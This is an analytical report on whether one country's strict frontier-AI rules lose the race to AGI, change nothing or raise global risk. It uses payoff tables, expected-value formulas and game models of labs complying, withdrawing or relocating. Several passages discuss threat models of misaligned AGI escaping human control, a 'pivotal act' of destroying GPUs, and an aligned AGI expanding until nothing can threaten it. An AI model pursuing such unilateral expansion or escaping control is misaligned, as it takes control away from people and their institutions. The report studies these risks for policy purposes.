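# National AI regulation in a race to AGI: when one country's strict rules cost it the race, change nothing or raise the risk

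## Background: regulators, AI companies and the race

National AI regulation is the set of binding rules that one jurisdiction (a country, a state, or a union such as the EU) imposes on artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns everyday harms such as fraud or deepfakes. A newer part concerns the most capable general models and the possibility that one of them could cause a global catastrophe. A country that inspects its own bridges makes them safer whatever its neighbours do, but restraining its own AI companies may give it very little protection from such a catastrophe if companies elsewhere build the dangerous system anyway.

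### AGI, alignment and the race

The RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the stronger term "superintelligence" for systems that substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity. Political speech now blurs the two, because Donald Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains.

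A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to Barnett and Scher, all three openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. The labs depend on other firms for chips and computing infrastructure. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, names Nvidia and TSMC as the chip makers and Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the infrastructure suppliers.

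An AGI is aligned if it does what its developers intend and stays under human control. The British Prime Minister's Office describes nearly the same idea in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), saying that AI should do what people want and that people should be able to notice and intervene when it doesn't. An aligned AGI won't necessarily treat everyone well. It could faithfully serve a rival government, which is why a country might fear coming second.

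Nobody knows how likely alignment is, so a regulator has to plan for both success and failure. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, but their position is one of the gloomier ones, and they work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for an international halt. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, calls itself "highly uncertain" in a letter of November 2026, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But it finds no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

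People speak of a race because they believe the first to reach AGI will gain an advantage that latecomers cannot overcome. Abraham and colleagues list influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. Chatham House says governments see the prize as a strategic advantage that no rival could match. Trump created a task force in October 2026 to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). There are several races at once, among states, among firms and among researchers, and Abraham and colleagues point out that they intensify each other. Each decision to speed up puts pressure on the others to do the same, including those who would rather be careful.

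The winner's gain is much less clear than the rhetoric suggests. Abraham and colleagues quote estimates of up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but these date from 2023 and cover the value of AI as a whole. They don't show how that value would be split between the country that comes first and everyone else.

### What strict rules can demand

Strict rules are binding safety duties that slow or limit frontier development, while lax rules impose no significant duties. Legislators can choose among several instruments, which take effect at different stages of a model's life.

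A duty to test before release requires a lab to check a finished model for dangerous abilities, or to let outsiders do it, and lets a regulator keep the model off the market if the results are bad. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that US senators were negotiating a similar draft, which would combine a legal duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models. A licence applies earlier, because the lab needs permission before it may train or operate models of a certain kind, and it can lose that permission.

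Limits on training go further, by capping the computation a lab may use to train a model or by forbidding some projects outright. Barnett and Scher see controls on specialised chips as a way to enforce such limits, because frontier training needs many thousands of these chips. A law can also use a computation threshold only to decide which developers have duties, without capping training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, does this by covering only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

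Under liability rules, a lab may release what it likes but must pay afterwards for the damage it causes. This gives it a reason to guard against harms it could afford to pay for, but less reason to guard against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or leave no working court to sue it in.

American proposals now cover most of this range. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists compulsory risk frameworks, mandatory kill switches and bans on superintelligence among the ideas being discussed. Some of the pressure comes from the industry. In November, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed principles for legislation that include testing, auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

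Whether a rule applies to development or to sale matters at least as much. A rule on development covers anyone who trains a model in the jurisdiction, so a lab can escape it by training elsewhere. The EU's AI Act relies largely on rules on sale, which cover anyone who offers a model to customers in the jurisdiction, wherever it was trained. A lab can escape these rules by giving up those customers.

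Rules on the sale of AI models also don't cover how a lab uses a model before selling it. A lab can use a powerful model internally for months, for instance to help build the next one. If the danger arises during that time, a test before release comes too late. Lori Trahan, one of the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, seems to have this problem in mind. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that her new version of the bill would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors with hardly any human work.

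### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Which rules a government can enforce depends on what it has within its borders.

The United States is the clearest example of a host country. Many of the largest AI companies have their staff, offices and computers there, so American law can directly regulate how they develop models. A host country also has the most to lose if these companies leave or fall behind.

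The European Union is mainly a market for AI. Chatham House notes that the EU has few frontier AI companies and little semiconductor manufacturing, and that critics accuse its policymakers of regulating without "skin in the game". The EU can set conditions for selling to customers there, but it can hardly forbid a training run in California.

Taiwan controls the supply of an input, advanced chips, because TSMC is based there. A government in that position could in principle slow frontier development abroad by withholding chips, even if its country had no AI lab and few buyers of AI.

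The categories overlap. The United States also belongs to the last one, because it decides which advanced chips American companies may sell to China. In practice, control over an input is incomplete. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. Chinese developers also rented computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the department did not issue an interim rule against this loophole until 16 November.

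### Where governments stand in late 2026

In early December 2026 the governments that matter most are discussing control of AI much more than they are legislating for it. The Trump administration prefers working with the companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president praised in remarks covered by Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Under the administration's voluntary accord, six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets them define the scope of their own oversight. Democrats, who take over both chambers of Congress in January,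 want binding duties, but Crowell & Moring expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Xi Jinping told Trump in November that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua. The two leaders also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions, but no written statement records this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, and Trump still opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI from its G20 presidency in 2027 and puts international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House judges that the EU, which went furthest with binding rules, has been shifting its emphasis from safety towards competitiveness.

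### The game theory in one table

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. For example, Anna and Ben fish the same lake. They are the players, and each has two strategies, to limit the catch or to fish freely. A payoff is what a player gets from a given pair of choices. In the table, the first number is Anna's payoff and the second is Ben's. The numbers are only illustrative.

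| | Ben limits his catch | Ben fishes freely |
|---|---|---|
| Anna limits her catch | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Anna fishes freely | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both hold back, the fish recover and each player gets 3. If only Anna holds back, Ben takes what she leaves, so he gets 4 and she gets 1. If neither does, the stock shrinks and each gets 2.

Anna's best response to a choice of Ben's is the strategy that gives her the most if he makes that choice. If Ben limits his catch, she gets 3 by limiting hers and 4 by fishing freely. If he fishes freely, she gets 1 by limiting hers and 2 by fishing freely. Fishing freely is her best response either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same holds for Ben, so both fish freely and get 2 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither player would gain by changing only their own choice. But both would get 3 if they both limited their catch.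 The game is a prisoner's dilemma because the players' dominant strategies lead to a result that is worse for both than another they could have reached.

Now suppose the village fines overfishing but can detect it only by comparing one catch with a more careful one. A lone overfisher is fined 2, so their payoff drops from 4 to 2. If both overfish, there is no careful catch to compare with, and neither is fined. Anna now does best to be careful if Ben is careful (3 against 2), but still does best to overfish if he overfishes (2 against 1). Neither strategy is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both overfish, which makes this a coordination game. Players who get stuck at 2 each do so because they doubt each other, since neither could gain by cheating on a careful partner.

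If Anna goes first and limits her catch where Ben can see it, the result depends on which game they are in. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ben fishes freely, and Anna gets 1 when she could have had 2. In the coordination game, he limits his catch too, and both get 3. Much of the dispute over national AI rules is about which game governments are in.

Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less weight to reducing risk. They find that countries tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste. When the perceived risk is larger, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that one of the two countries will build AGI and that governments control the pace of their companies. These assumptions may fit the United States and China, but the model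 leaves out countries that are only markets for AI and labs that can move to another country.

### Futile, counterproductive and costly

Rules are futile if they leave the probability of a global AI catastrophe unchanged, and counterproductive if they raise it. Separately, rules are costly for the country that makes them if, leaving AGI aside, their local costs exceed their local benefits.

A rule that is futile against global risk can therefore still be a good rule. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a state legislator in Utah, wants American states to keep authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online, and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. A state law against deepfakes probably doesn't change the odds of a global catastrophe, but it may still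 be well worth having for the people who live there.

State rules can also have bad effects. At the same event Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. If a state lost useful services this way without reducing the global risk, its rules would be both futile and harmful. It is hard to establish how large such losses are. Schruers's association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

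A demanding test before release might also cost a country money and slow it down, yet lower the risk for everyone. Most of the benefit then goes to foreigners who paid nothing, so a government that considers only its own citizens will do too little to reduce the risk. Rules can also be popular at home but counterproductive, for example if they protect local customers from faulty products but push the training of the next model to a place with weaker oversight.

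## The argument that strict rules either lose the race or change nothing

Opponents of strict national rules on frontier AI often argue that if one country slows down its labs and its rivals don't, a rival will build AGI first. If that AGI is aligned, the careful country has lost the race. If it is misaligned, everyone suffers the same catastrophe, and the careful country's rules have protected nobody. These opponents conclude that strict rules either lose the race or change nothing, so the country is better off without them.

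The argument concerns rules that bind only a country's own labs. A government that could also hold back its rivals, through an enforceable treaty or control over chips, would face a different choice. The argument appeals largely because regulation is lacking elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) judged that no meaningful regulation governs either the race among companies or the one between the two superpowers, and that the only constraints are financial and physical. A lab that moves abroad to escape one country's rules may therefore find no comparable rules there.

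### The payoff table

The argument uses three quantities, all measured relative to a world without AGI. A is what the regulating jurisdiction gains if a lab at home builds the first AGI and it is aligned, and B is what it gains if a lab abroad does so. c is the loss every jurisdiction suffers if the first AGI is misaligned, wherever it is built.

The table assumes that strict rules drive all frontier development abroad. Lax rules keep the country in the race, which it may win or lose.

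| | AGI aligned | AGI misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | B | −c |
| Lax rules | A or B, depending on who builds it first | −c |

As an illustration, let A be 10, B be 4 and c be 40. If the AGI is aligned, the country gets 4 under strict rules and either 4 or 10 under lax ones. If it is misaligned, the country loses 40 either way. Lax rules are never worse and sometimes better, which makes them weakly dominant. (In the fishing example, fishing freely was strictly dominant because it was better in every column.)

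A government that accepts the table doesn't need to know how likely alignment is. Lax rules do at least as well as strict ones in either column, so it should prefer them whether it expects loss of control or expects everything to go well. This is a large part of the argument's appeal, because so little is known about the odds.

### The premises

The argument depends on five premises:

- The labs can exit. Here this means that they move development abroad. The argument works equally well if they stay but slow down so much that foreign labs overtake them. Withdrawing a product from local customers would not be enough, because the lab could go on developing it at home.
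- A exceeds B, so coming second is costly.
- Misalignment harms all jurisdictions equally.
- The rules do not change the chance of alignment anywhere, at home or abroad.
- The first AGI settles the matter, so nothing that happens later can change the result much.

The argument also requires that strict rules have no net local benefit, a condition that people rarely mention. Let h be the local benefits of strict rules minus their local costs, leaving AGI aside. Strict rules then give B + h in one column and −c + h in the other. If h is positive, strict rules are better whenever the AGI is misaligned, so lax rules no longer dominate.

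People who otherwise disagree share the premise of equal harm. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against the plan for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, warns that if the United States fights China in an AGI race, "the only winners will be machines". The essay uses this shared catastrophe to argue against racing at all, while opponents of strict rules use it to argue that holding back alone is pointless. The two arguments are compatible if racing is bad for everyone but no single country can stop it.

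The premise might still be false for smaller disasters. An AGI that escapes control but stays confined to one region would do the most damage there. A country that had driven its labs away would suffer less than the country that took them in, so strict rules would have an advantage in the misaligned column too.

### Does the first AGI settle the matter?

*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, a post from August 2023, argues that the race to AGI has no finish line, because the existence of an aligned AGI doesn't by itself stop somebody else from building a misaligned one later, whether on purpose or through carelessness. On this view, people are safe only if nobody ever builds a misaligned one.

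Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has suggested a way out that he calls a pivotal act, in which the developers of the first aligned AGI use it to make sure that nobody can build a misaligned one afterwards. His usual example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips needed to train AI. But when the post came out, the labs didn't appear to be planning anything like this. They and the governments were talking about regulation to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. If that is the plan, regulation has to continue after the first aligned AGI is built, and it has to bind nearly everyone.

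One commenter on the post called a pivotal act compulsion of all humanity and doubted that any politician could endorse it. Another replied that this objection misunderstands the purpose of the concept, which is to make developers state a concrete, limited use for an early AGI that they can't yet trust with everything.

Another commenter rejects the post's main claim. In this commenter's view, an aligned AGI that could do AI research and run industry and security forces would keep growing until no latecomer, including a misaligned AI, could threaten it. It could claim unused resources in space and build an enormous industrial base. It could also block engineered diseases with physical barriers, detection and sterilisation, find software flaws before attackers did, and meet each nuclear missile with vast numbers of interceptors. If this is right, the first aligned AGI would settle the matter,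 though only after a period of expansion.

The post's author replied that an aligned AGI has to do what people want, and people may not want it to expand like that. The public would probably find such expansion frightening and try to limit it. It is also uncertain whether an AI powerful enough to take over the world would be powerful enough to industrialise space. The commenter conceded that the politics would be hard. Rival states would have to verify each other's restraint or expand quickly, and if they couldn't agree, all their options would look "scary and abrupt".

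Neither side can cite evidence from real systems, so the premise remains unresolved. But the commenter's case depends on the first AGI having a long enough lead to build its defences. In a close race that lead would be short, and opponents of strict rules usually stress that the race is close. It is hard to argue both that a small delay would lose the race and that the winner would be safe from everyone just behind.

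Suppose that after an aligned first AGI, a later system still has a one-in-four chance of causing the same catastrophe. Using the table's values, an aligned AGI at home is then worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5, and one abroad is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 40 = −7. The advantage of winning shrinks from 6 to 4.5, and the one-in-four chance of catastrophe matters much more than who came first. A country with working tests, licences and inspectors might help to lower that chance if other countries adopted its methods.

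That argument doesn't support every lasting regime. Another commenter objects that an authority able to prevent unauthorised AGI for good would have to be more stable than any state in history and would need surveillance powers that its rulers could turn against dissidents. Someone who takes this danger seriously may prefer to bet on a strong aligned AGI after all.

The misaligned column has a similar weakness. If the first misaligned AGI were weak enough for people to shut it down, the loss would be smaller than c, and governments could learn from the accident before a stronger system arrived. The strictness of their rules when it arrived could matter a lot.

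### When dominance reasoning fails

Even if the first AGI does settle the matter, the table can mislead because it omits how the rules affect the chance of each column.

Titelbaum's *Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the mistake with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 20 to him if he hasn't studied and 18 if he has. Failing is worth −3 if he hasn't studied and −5 if he has. He concludes that he shouldn't study, because not studying leaves him better off by 2 whether he passes or fails. But he has forgotten that studying makes him more likely to pass.

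Dominance reasoning is sound in other cases. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1983), in *The Sure Thing Principle*, quotes an example from the statistician L. J. Savage. A businessman is thinking about buying a property, and the outcome of the next presidential election affects how attractive it is. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew the Democrat was. So he buys. The reasoning works because his purchase doesn't affect the election.

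Jeffrey discussed the fallacy in *The Logic of Decision*, under the heading "Dominance, and a Fallacy", using the example of nuclear disarmament. A country must choose whether to arm, and its rival will make the same choice. War is worse if both have nuclear weapons, and peace is better without them because there can be no nuclear accidents. Titelbaum gives the following numbers for the example, with the probabilities that a believer in deterrence might assign.

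| | War | Peace | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 (probability 0.1) | 0 (probability 0.9) | −10 |
| Disarm | −50 (probability 0.8) | 50 (probability 0.2) | −30 |

Disarming dominates because its payoff is higher by 50 in both columns. But arming has the higher expected payoff (the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities) because it makes war much less likely. The expected payoff is −100 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = −10 for arming and −50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = −30 for disarming. Somebody who thinks that weapons don't affect the chance of war should still disarm.

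Jeffrey's remedy was to add a premise, which the blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) quotes from his book: "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed". An advocate of disarmament could defend that premise by granting that deterrence prevents some wars but claiming that it causes enough accidental wars to cancel the benefit. That is a claim about the causes of war, so she would need evidence beyond the table to support it.

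The argument against strict AI rules has the same structure. Governments consider such rules because they hope to make alignment more likely, which would shift probability from the misaligned column to the aligned one. Comparing the rows one column at a time leaves out that shift, which is the main possible benefit of the rules.

A defender of the argument can correctly answer that the rules can't improve the work of labs that have left. But the probabilities of the aligned and misaligned columns are the same with or without strict rules only if the foreign labs that take over the race are also exactly as likely to succeed at alignment as the labs at home would have been. If the foreign labs are less careful, exit makes the misaligned column more likely, and strict rules are worse than the table suggests. Strict rules are better than it suggests if foreign governments copy them, because the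 aligned column then becomes more likely.

If the columns also record whether the first AGI is built at home or abroad, there are four possible outcomes, since the AGI can be aligned or misaligned in either case. Under either set of rules, an aligned AGI gives A if it is built at home and B if it is built abroad, and a misaligned one gives −c. With h at zero, the strict and lax rows are identical, and neither dominates. Lax rules seemed to dominate in the smaller table only because its strict row was based on the assumption that the race was lost. The disagreement is therefore entirely about how the rules change the probabilities of the four outcomes.

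These must be changes that the rules cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. If one twin cooperates, that is good evidence that the other will too, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate. If two governments are under similar pressures, strict rules in one might be a sign that the other is about to adopt them anyway, in which case the first government's rules wouldn't be the cause of the second's. Likewise, a country with strict rules and few labs may never have had many, so its example doesn't show that strict rules drive labs out.

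### The general formulas

In *Decision*, a later text, Jeffrey values an option by the payoff a person should expect if they choose it. Applying this to AI rules means working out the probability of each outcome under strict rules and under lax rules, then comparing the expected payoffs. The formulas below are based on this method but are original to this report.

They need six probabilities:

- q0 and q1 are the probabilities that the first AGI comes from a lab under the jurisdiction's rules, when these are lax (q0) or strict (q1).
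- a0 and a1 are the probabilities that an AGI from the jurisdiction is aligned, under lax (a0) or strict (a1) rules.
- r0 and r1 are the probabilities that an AGI from abroad is aligned, when the jurisdiction's rules are lax (r0) or strict (r1).

Under lax rules a safe outcome can come about in two ways. The first AGI comes from home and is aligned, with probability q0a0, or it comes from abroad and is aligned, with probability (1 − q0)r0. The chance of a safe outcome is the sum:

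q0a0 + (1 − q0)r0

Under strict rules it is:

q1a1 + (1 − q1)r1

Subtracting the lax sum from the strict one and regrouping gives three parts.

Change in the chance of a safe outcome = q1(a1 − a0) − (q0 − q1)(a0 − r0) + (1 − q1)(r1 − r0)

The home effect, q1(a1 − a0), is the improvement in alignment at home multiplied by the chance that the first AGI still comes from there. Even excellent rules have no home effect if every lab has left.

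The term (q0 − q1)(a0 − r0) is the displacement effect. The difference q0 − q1 is the probability that strict rules move the first AGI from home to abroad, and a0 − r0 is how much safer the home labs would have been under lax rules than the foreign labs. Displacement raises the risk if the home labs would have been safer, which is why the formula subtracts this term, and lowers it if the foreign labs are safer.

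The remaining part, (1 − q1)(r1 − r0), is the foreign effect. It equals the change in alignment abroad that the rules cause, multiplied by the chance that the first AGI comes from abroad. It is positive if other governments copy the rules or foreign labs adopt the safety methods that the rules produce. It is negative if rivals respond by doing less safety work.

The jurisdiction's own payoff requires one more step. An aligned AGI at home is better than a catastrophe by A + c, since the country gains A and avoids losing c. An aligned AGI abroad is better than a catastrophe by B + c. Under lax rules, the expected payoff is therefore:

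−c + q0a0(A + c) + (1 − q0)r0(B + c)

Under strict rules, the same expression applies with q1, a1 and r1, plus h. The difference between the two cases has the same three parts as before, each with its value to the jurisdiction.

Change in the jurisdiction's payoff = q1(a1 − a0)(A + c) − (q0 − q1)[a0(A + c) − r0(B + c)] + (1 − q1)(r1 − r0)(B + c) + h

The home effect is now weighted by A + c, because extra safety at home both avoids the catastrophe and secures the larger prize. The foreign effect is weighted by B + c. The term in square brackets compares an AGI built at home under lax rules with one built abroad. It is positive if the two are equally safe and A exceeds B, so displacement can hurt the country even when it doesn't change global risk.

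The original argument is a special case. Full exit means that q1 is zero, so the home effect disappears. If the rules don't change the chance of alignment anywhere, and exit doesn't either, then a0, r0 and r1 are all equal. The displacement effect on safety is then zero, and so is the foreign effect. The chance of a safe outcome doesn't change, exactly as the argument claims. In the payoff formula, the bracket shrinks to a0(A − B), and if h is zero the country loses:

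q0 · a0 · (A − B)

This is the chance that the country would have won the race with an aligned AGI, multiplied by the extra value of winning. Strict rules would still be worth having if their local benefits h exceeded this product. The catastrophe c drops out of the calculation because the rules don't change its probability.

The formulas are also limited, because they assume that somebody eventually builds an AGI and that the first one determines the outcome. They have no separate term for delay. If strict rules slow everyone down and researchers use the time to solve alignment problems, this appears only as a higher a1 or r1.

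### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real odds. As before, A is 10, B is 4 and c is 40. The country has a 30 per cent chance of building the first AGI under lax rules (q0 = 0.3). Its labs are slightly more careful than foreign ones, so a0 is 0.85, while r0 and r1 are both 0.80. Strict rules raise the chance of alignment at home to 0.95 (a1), and h is zero.

| | Chance that the first AGI comes from home | Chance that it is aligned | Expected payoff | Change in payoff |
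|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax rules | 0.3 | 0.815 | −2.61 | |
| Strict rules, no exit | 0.3 | 0.845 | −1.11 | +1.50 |
| Strict rules, partial exit | 0.1 | 0.815 | −3.57 | −0.96 |
| Strict rules, full exit | 0 | 0.800 | −4.80 | −2.19 |

If no lab exits, only the home effect remains. Safety rises by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, and the payoff rises by 0.03 × 50 = 1.5. In this case, strict rules benefit both the country and everyone else.

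With partial exit, q1 falls to 0.1, so safer labs at home raise the chance of a safe outcome by only 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01. Displacement lowers it by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which leaves it unchanged. The country is still 0.96 worse off, because it gains 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 from safer labs at home and loses 0.2 × (42.5 − 35.2) = 1.46 from displacement. In the terms of the previous section, the rules are futile against global risk and also set the country back in the race.

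A bigger catastrophe wouldn't strengthen the case for strict rules here. The rules don't change the probability of catastrophe, so the loss is 0.96 whether c is 40 or 400. If no lab exits, by contrast, raising c from 40 to 400 increases the gain from 1.5 to 12.3. People who worry most about catastrophe should therefore care less about who wins and more about whether the rules change the chance of alignment.

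Strict rules that drive out all the home labs "change nothing" about safety only if labs at home and abroad are equally safe. In this example the home labs were a little safer than the foreign ones, so full exit lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 0.815 to 0.80, and the rules are counterproductive. If alignment were 0.80 everywhere, full exit would leave safety unchanged, so the rules would be futile, and they would cost the country 0.3 × 0.80 × 6 = 1.44.

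Between these cases, strict rules can make the world safer but leave the country worse off. Safety improves if q1 is above 0.10, but the country's own payoff improves only if q1 is above about 0.18. At 0.15, the chance of a safe outcome rises by 0.0075, while the country's payoff falls by about 0.35. A government that considers only its own payoff would reject such rules, even though they would make its citizens safer too.

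The expected payoff is negative in every row of the table, so the country would do better if nobody built AGI, which would give it zero. An AGI from abroad would be worth having only if its chance of being aligned were above 40/44, or about 91 per cent. The table leaves out the option of a world without AGI because one country's rules can't bring it about. But a government with these payoffs would have good reason to want an international agreement, whatever it decided about its own rules.

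Small changes abroad can reverse the result. In the partial exit case, suppose the country's example raises the chance of alignment abroad from 0.80 to 0.83. This adds 0.9 × 0.03 × 44, or about 1.19, to the country's payoff and turns the loss of 0.96 into a gain of about 0.23. If rivals hurry instead and their chance of alignment falls to 0.79, the loss grows to about 1.36. Changes abroad have such a large effect because the first AGI probably comes from abroad in any case.

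The effect of rules abroad matters even more for a jurisdiction that is mainly a market, like the EU. If its chance of hosting the first AGI is only 1 per cent and the other numbers stay the same, the home effect would be worth 0.01 × 0.10 × 50 = 0.05, even if no lab left. Raising the chance of alignment abroad by one percentage point would be worth about 0.44, nearly nine times as much. Such a jurisdiction is very unlikely to win the race anyway, so the case for its strict rules depends on what they change abroad and on their local benefits.

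## Exit: when AI companies comply, withdraw or move

In the worked example, strict rules left the country 1.50 better off if no lab left and 2.19 worse off if every lab did. The difference comes from the gap between q0, the chance that the first AGI comes from the country under lax rules, and q1, the same chance under strict rules.

Strict rules can lower a country's chance of winning the race in two ways. Labs may move their development abroad, or they may stay and fall behind because the rules slow them down. A fall from 0.3 to 0.1 could mean that labs with two-thirds of the country's chances have left, or that every lab stayed but lost two-thirds of its chances to faster rivals. A government can discourage labs from leaving by making its rules hard to escape, but to help the ones that stay keep up, it needs rules they can satisfy quickly.

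A lab that only withdraws a product loses much less ground in the race, because it gives up just some of the revenue it could have spent on research.

### A game in three steps

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes a game between a government and the companies it wants to regulate. First, the government decides whether to regulate a technology that may harm its citizens. It usually starts with conduct inside its own borders, where it has police, courts and agencies and can detect violations more cheaply.

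In the second step, a company complies or evades. Evasion means moving an activity to a country with laxer rules while still hoping to serve customers in the original one. This is hard for a company with large physical assets, because the government can seize them or stop its goods at the border. It is much easier for a digital service. Google, for example, scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence. It so avoided liability in the EU, while Europeans could still use the service.

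In the third step, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. The US Congress extended its law with the CLOUD Act in 2018, after a court had ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. The act obliges American companies to hand over data under a warrant or subpoena, wherever they store it.

The game can end in four ways:

- The government makes no rules, because it thinks the harm is small or the policing too expensive.
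- Companies comply.
- Some companies comply and others evade, and the government puts up with the evasion.
- Companies withdraw from the market.

The article assigns no payoffs, so this report uses its own illustrative numbers. A lab earns 10 from the country's customers. Complying costs it 4, and moving abroad costs it 2. The government gains 5 if the rules remove the harm and loses 1 if the lab takes its jobs abroad. Enforcing the rules abroad costs the government 3. If the product disappears, customers lose 1, and the government counts that loss as its own.

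| | Lab | Government |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 10 | 0 |
| Rules, and the lab complies | 6 | 5 |
| Rules, and the lab withdraws its product | 0 | 4 |
| Rules, the lab moves, and the government tolerates it | 8 | −1 |
| Rules, the lab moves, and the government extends its rules | 4 | 1 |

In the last row, the lab complies from abroad because it has already paid to move and would lose 2 if it gave up the market.

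Game theorists solve a game like this backwards. If the lab moves, the government gets 1 by extending its rules and −1 by tolerating the move, so it extends them. The lab foresees this. It would get 4 by moving, 0 by withdrawing and 6 by complying, so it complies. The government foresees that too, so it regulates, which gives it 5 instead of the 0 it would get by not regulating. The move itself would do the lab little harm in this example, but the lab stays because the rules would still apply to it.

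Now suppose that enforcing the rules abroad lowers the government's payoff by 7. Extending the rules to a lab that moved would give the government 5 − 1 − 7 = −3, so the government would tolerate the move and get −1. The lab would therefore respond to rules by moving, which gives it 8. The government expects this and makes no rules, so the lab stays.

Adding a second lab can produce the mixed outcome. Suppose this lab has large data centres, so moving would reduce its payoff by 6, to 4. It complies, while the first lab moves. The government gets 5 from the second lab and −1 from the first, for a total of 4. That is more than it would get with no rules, so it regulates and accepts the first lab's evasion.

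In the withdrawal case, the lab and the enforcement cost of 3 are the original ones, but compliance costs 12. If the lab moved and the government extended its rules, the lab would give up the market and be left with −2. The government would get 5 − 1 − 1 − 3 = 0, which is better than the −1 it gets by tolerating the move, so it would extend them. The lab therefore expects −2 from either moving or complying, and does best to withdraw at once.

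That result depends on how much the country wants the product. If customers would lose 3 without it, extending the rules would leave the government with −2, so it would tolerate the move instead. The lab wouldn't believe a threat to extend the rules, so it would move, and the government, foreseeing this, wouldn't regulate.

Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies know that governments can respond. But companies can also encourage lax rules elsewhere by sharing the gains from moving with the country that takes them in, which gives that country a reason to keep its rules weak. Their example is Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. As more companies settled there, Ireland had more reason to cater to them, while some of the harm fell on other EU countries. Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with similar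 incentives.

### When a lab withdraws and when it moves

A lab has to decide where to sell and where to develop. The decisions are separate, and different rules bear on each.

It withdraws a product when:

cost of complying with the rules on sale > earnings from the market

It moves development when:

saving from escaping the rules on development > cost of moving

Earnings should include what the lab would lose by leaving customers to a competitor. Moving means paying for new premises and computing power, and losing the staff who refuse to go. The lab also needs investors who will follow it and courts that will protect its property. Moving takes time, and the delay is a serious disadvantage in a close race.

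| | Keeps selling in the country | Stops selling there |
|---|---|---|
| Develops in the country | Bound by both sets of rules | Escapes the rules on sale |
| Develops abroad | Escapes the rules on development | Escapes both |

Suppose a lab earns 10 from a country. The country's rules on sales cost it 2, its rules on development cost it 3, and moving would cost it 5. The lab stays, since moving would save only 3. If the country then requires a licence that delays training and costs the lab another 6, moving would save 9, so the lab moves. It still pays 2 to sell to customers in the country it left. If all the rules had applied to sales, moving would have saved it nothing.

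The example suggests that labs will tolerate expensive paperwork more readily than delay. A large lab can afford to hire staff to write safety reports, but it can't easily make up a six-month delay in a race. Licences and limits on training are therefore more likely than duties to publish or report to drive development abroad, though they may also do more for safety.

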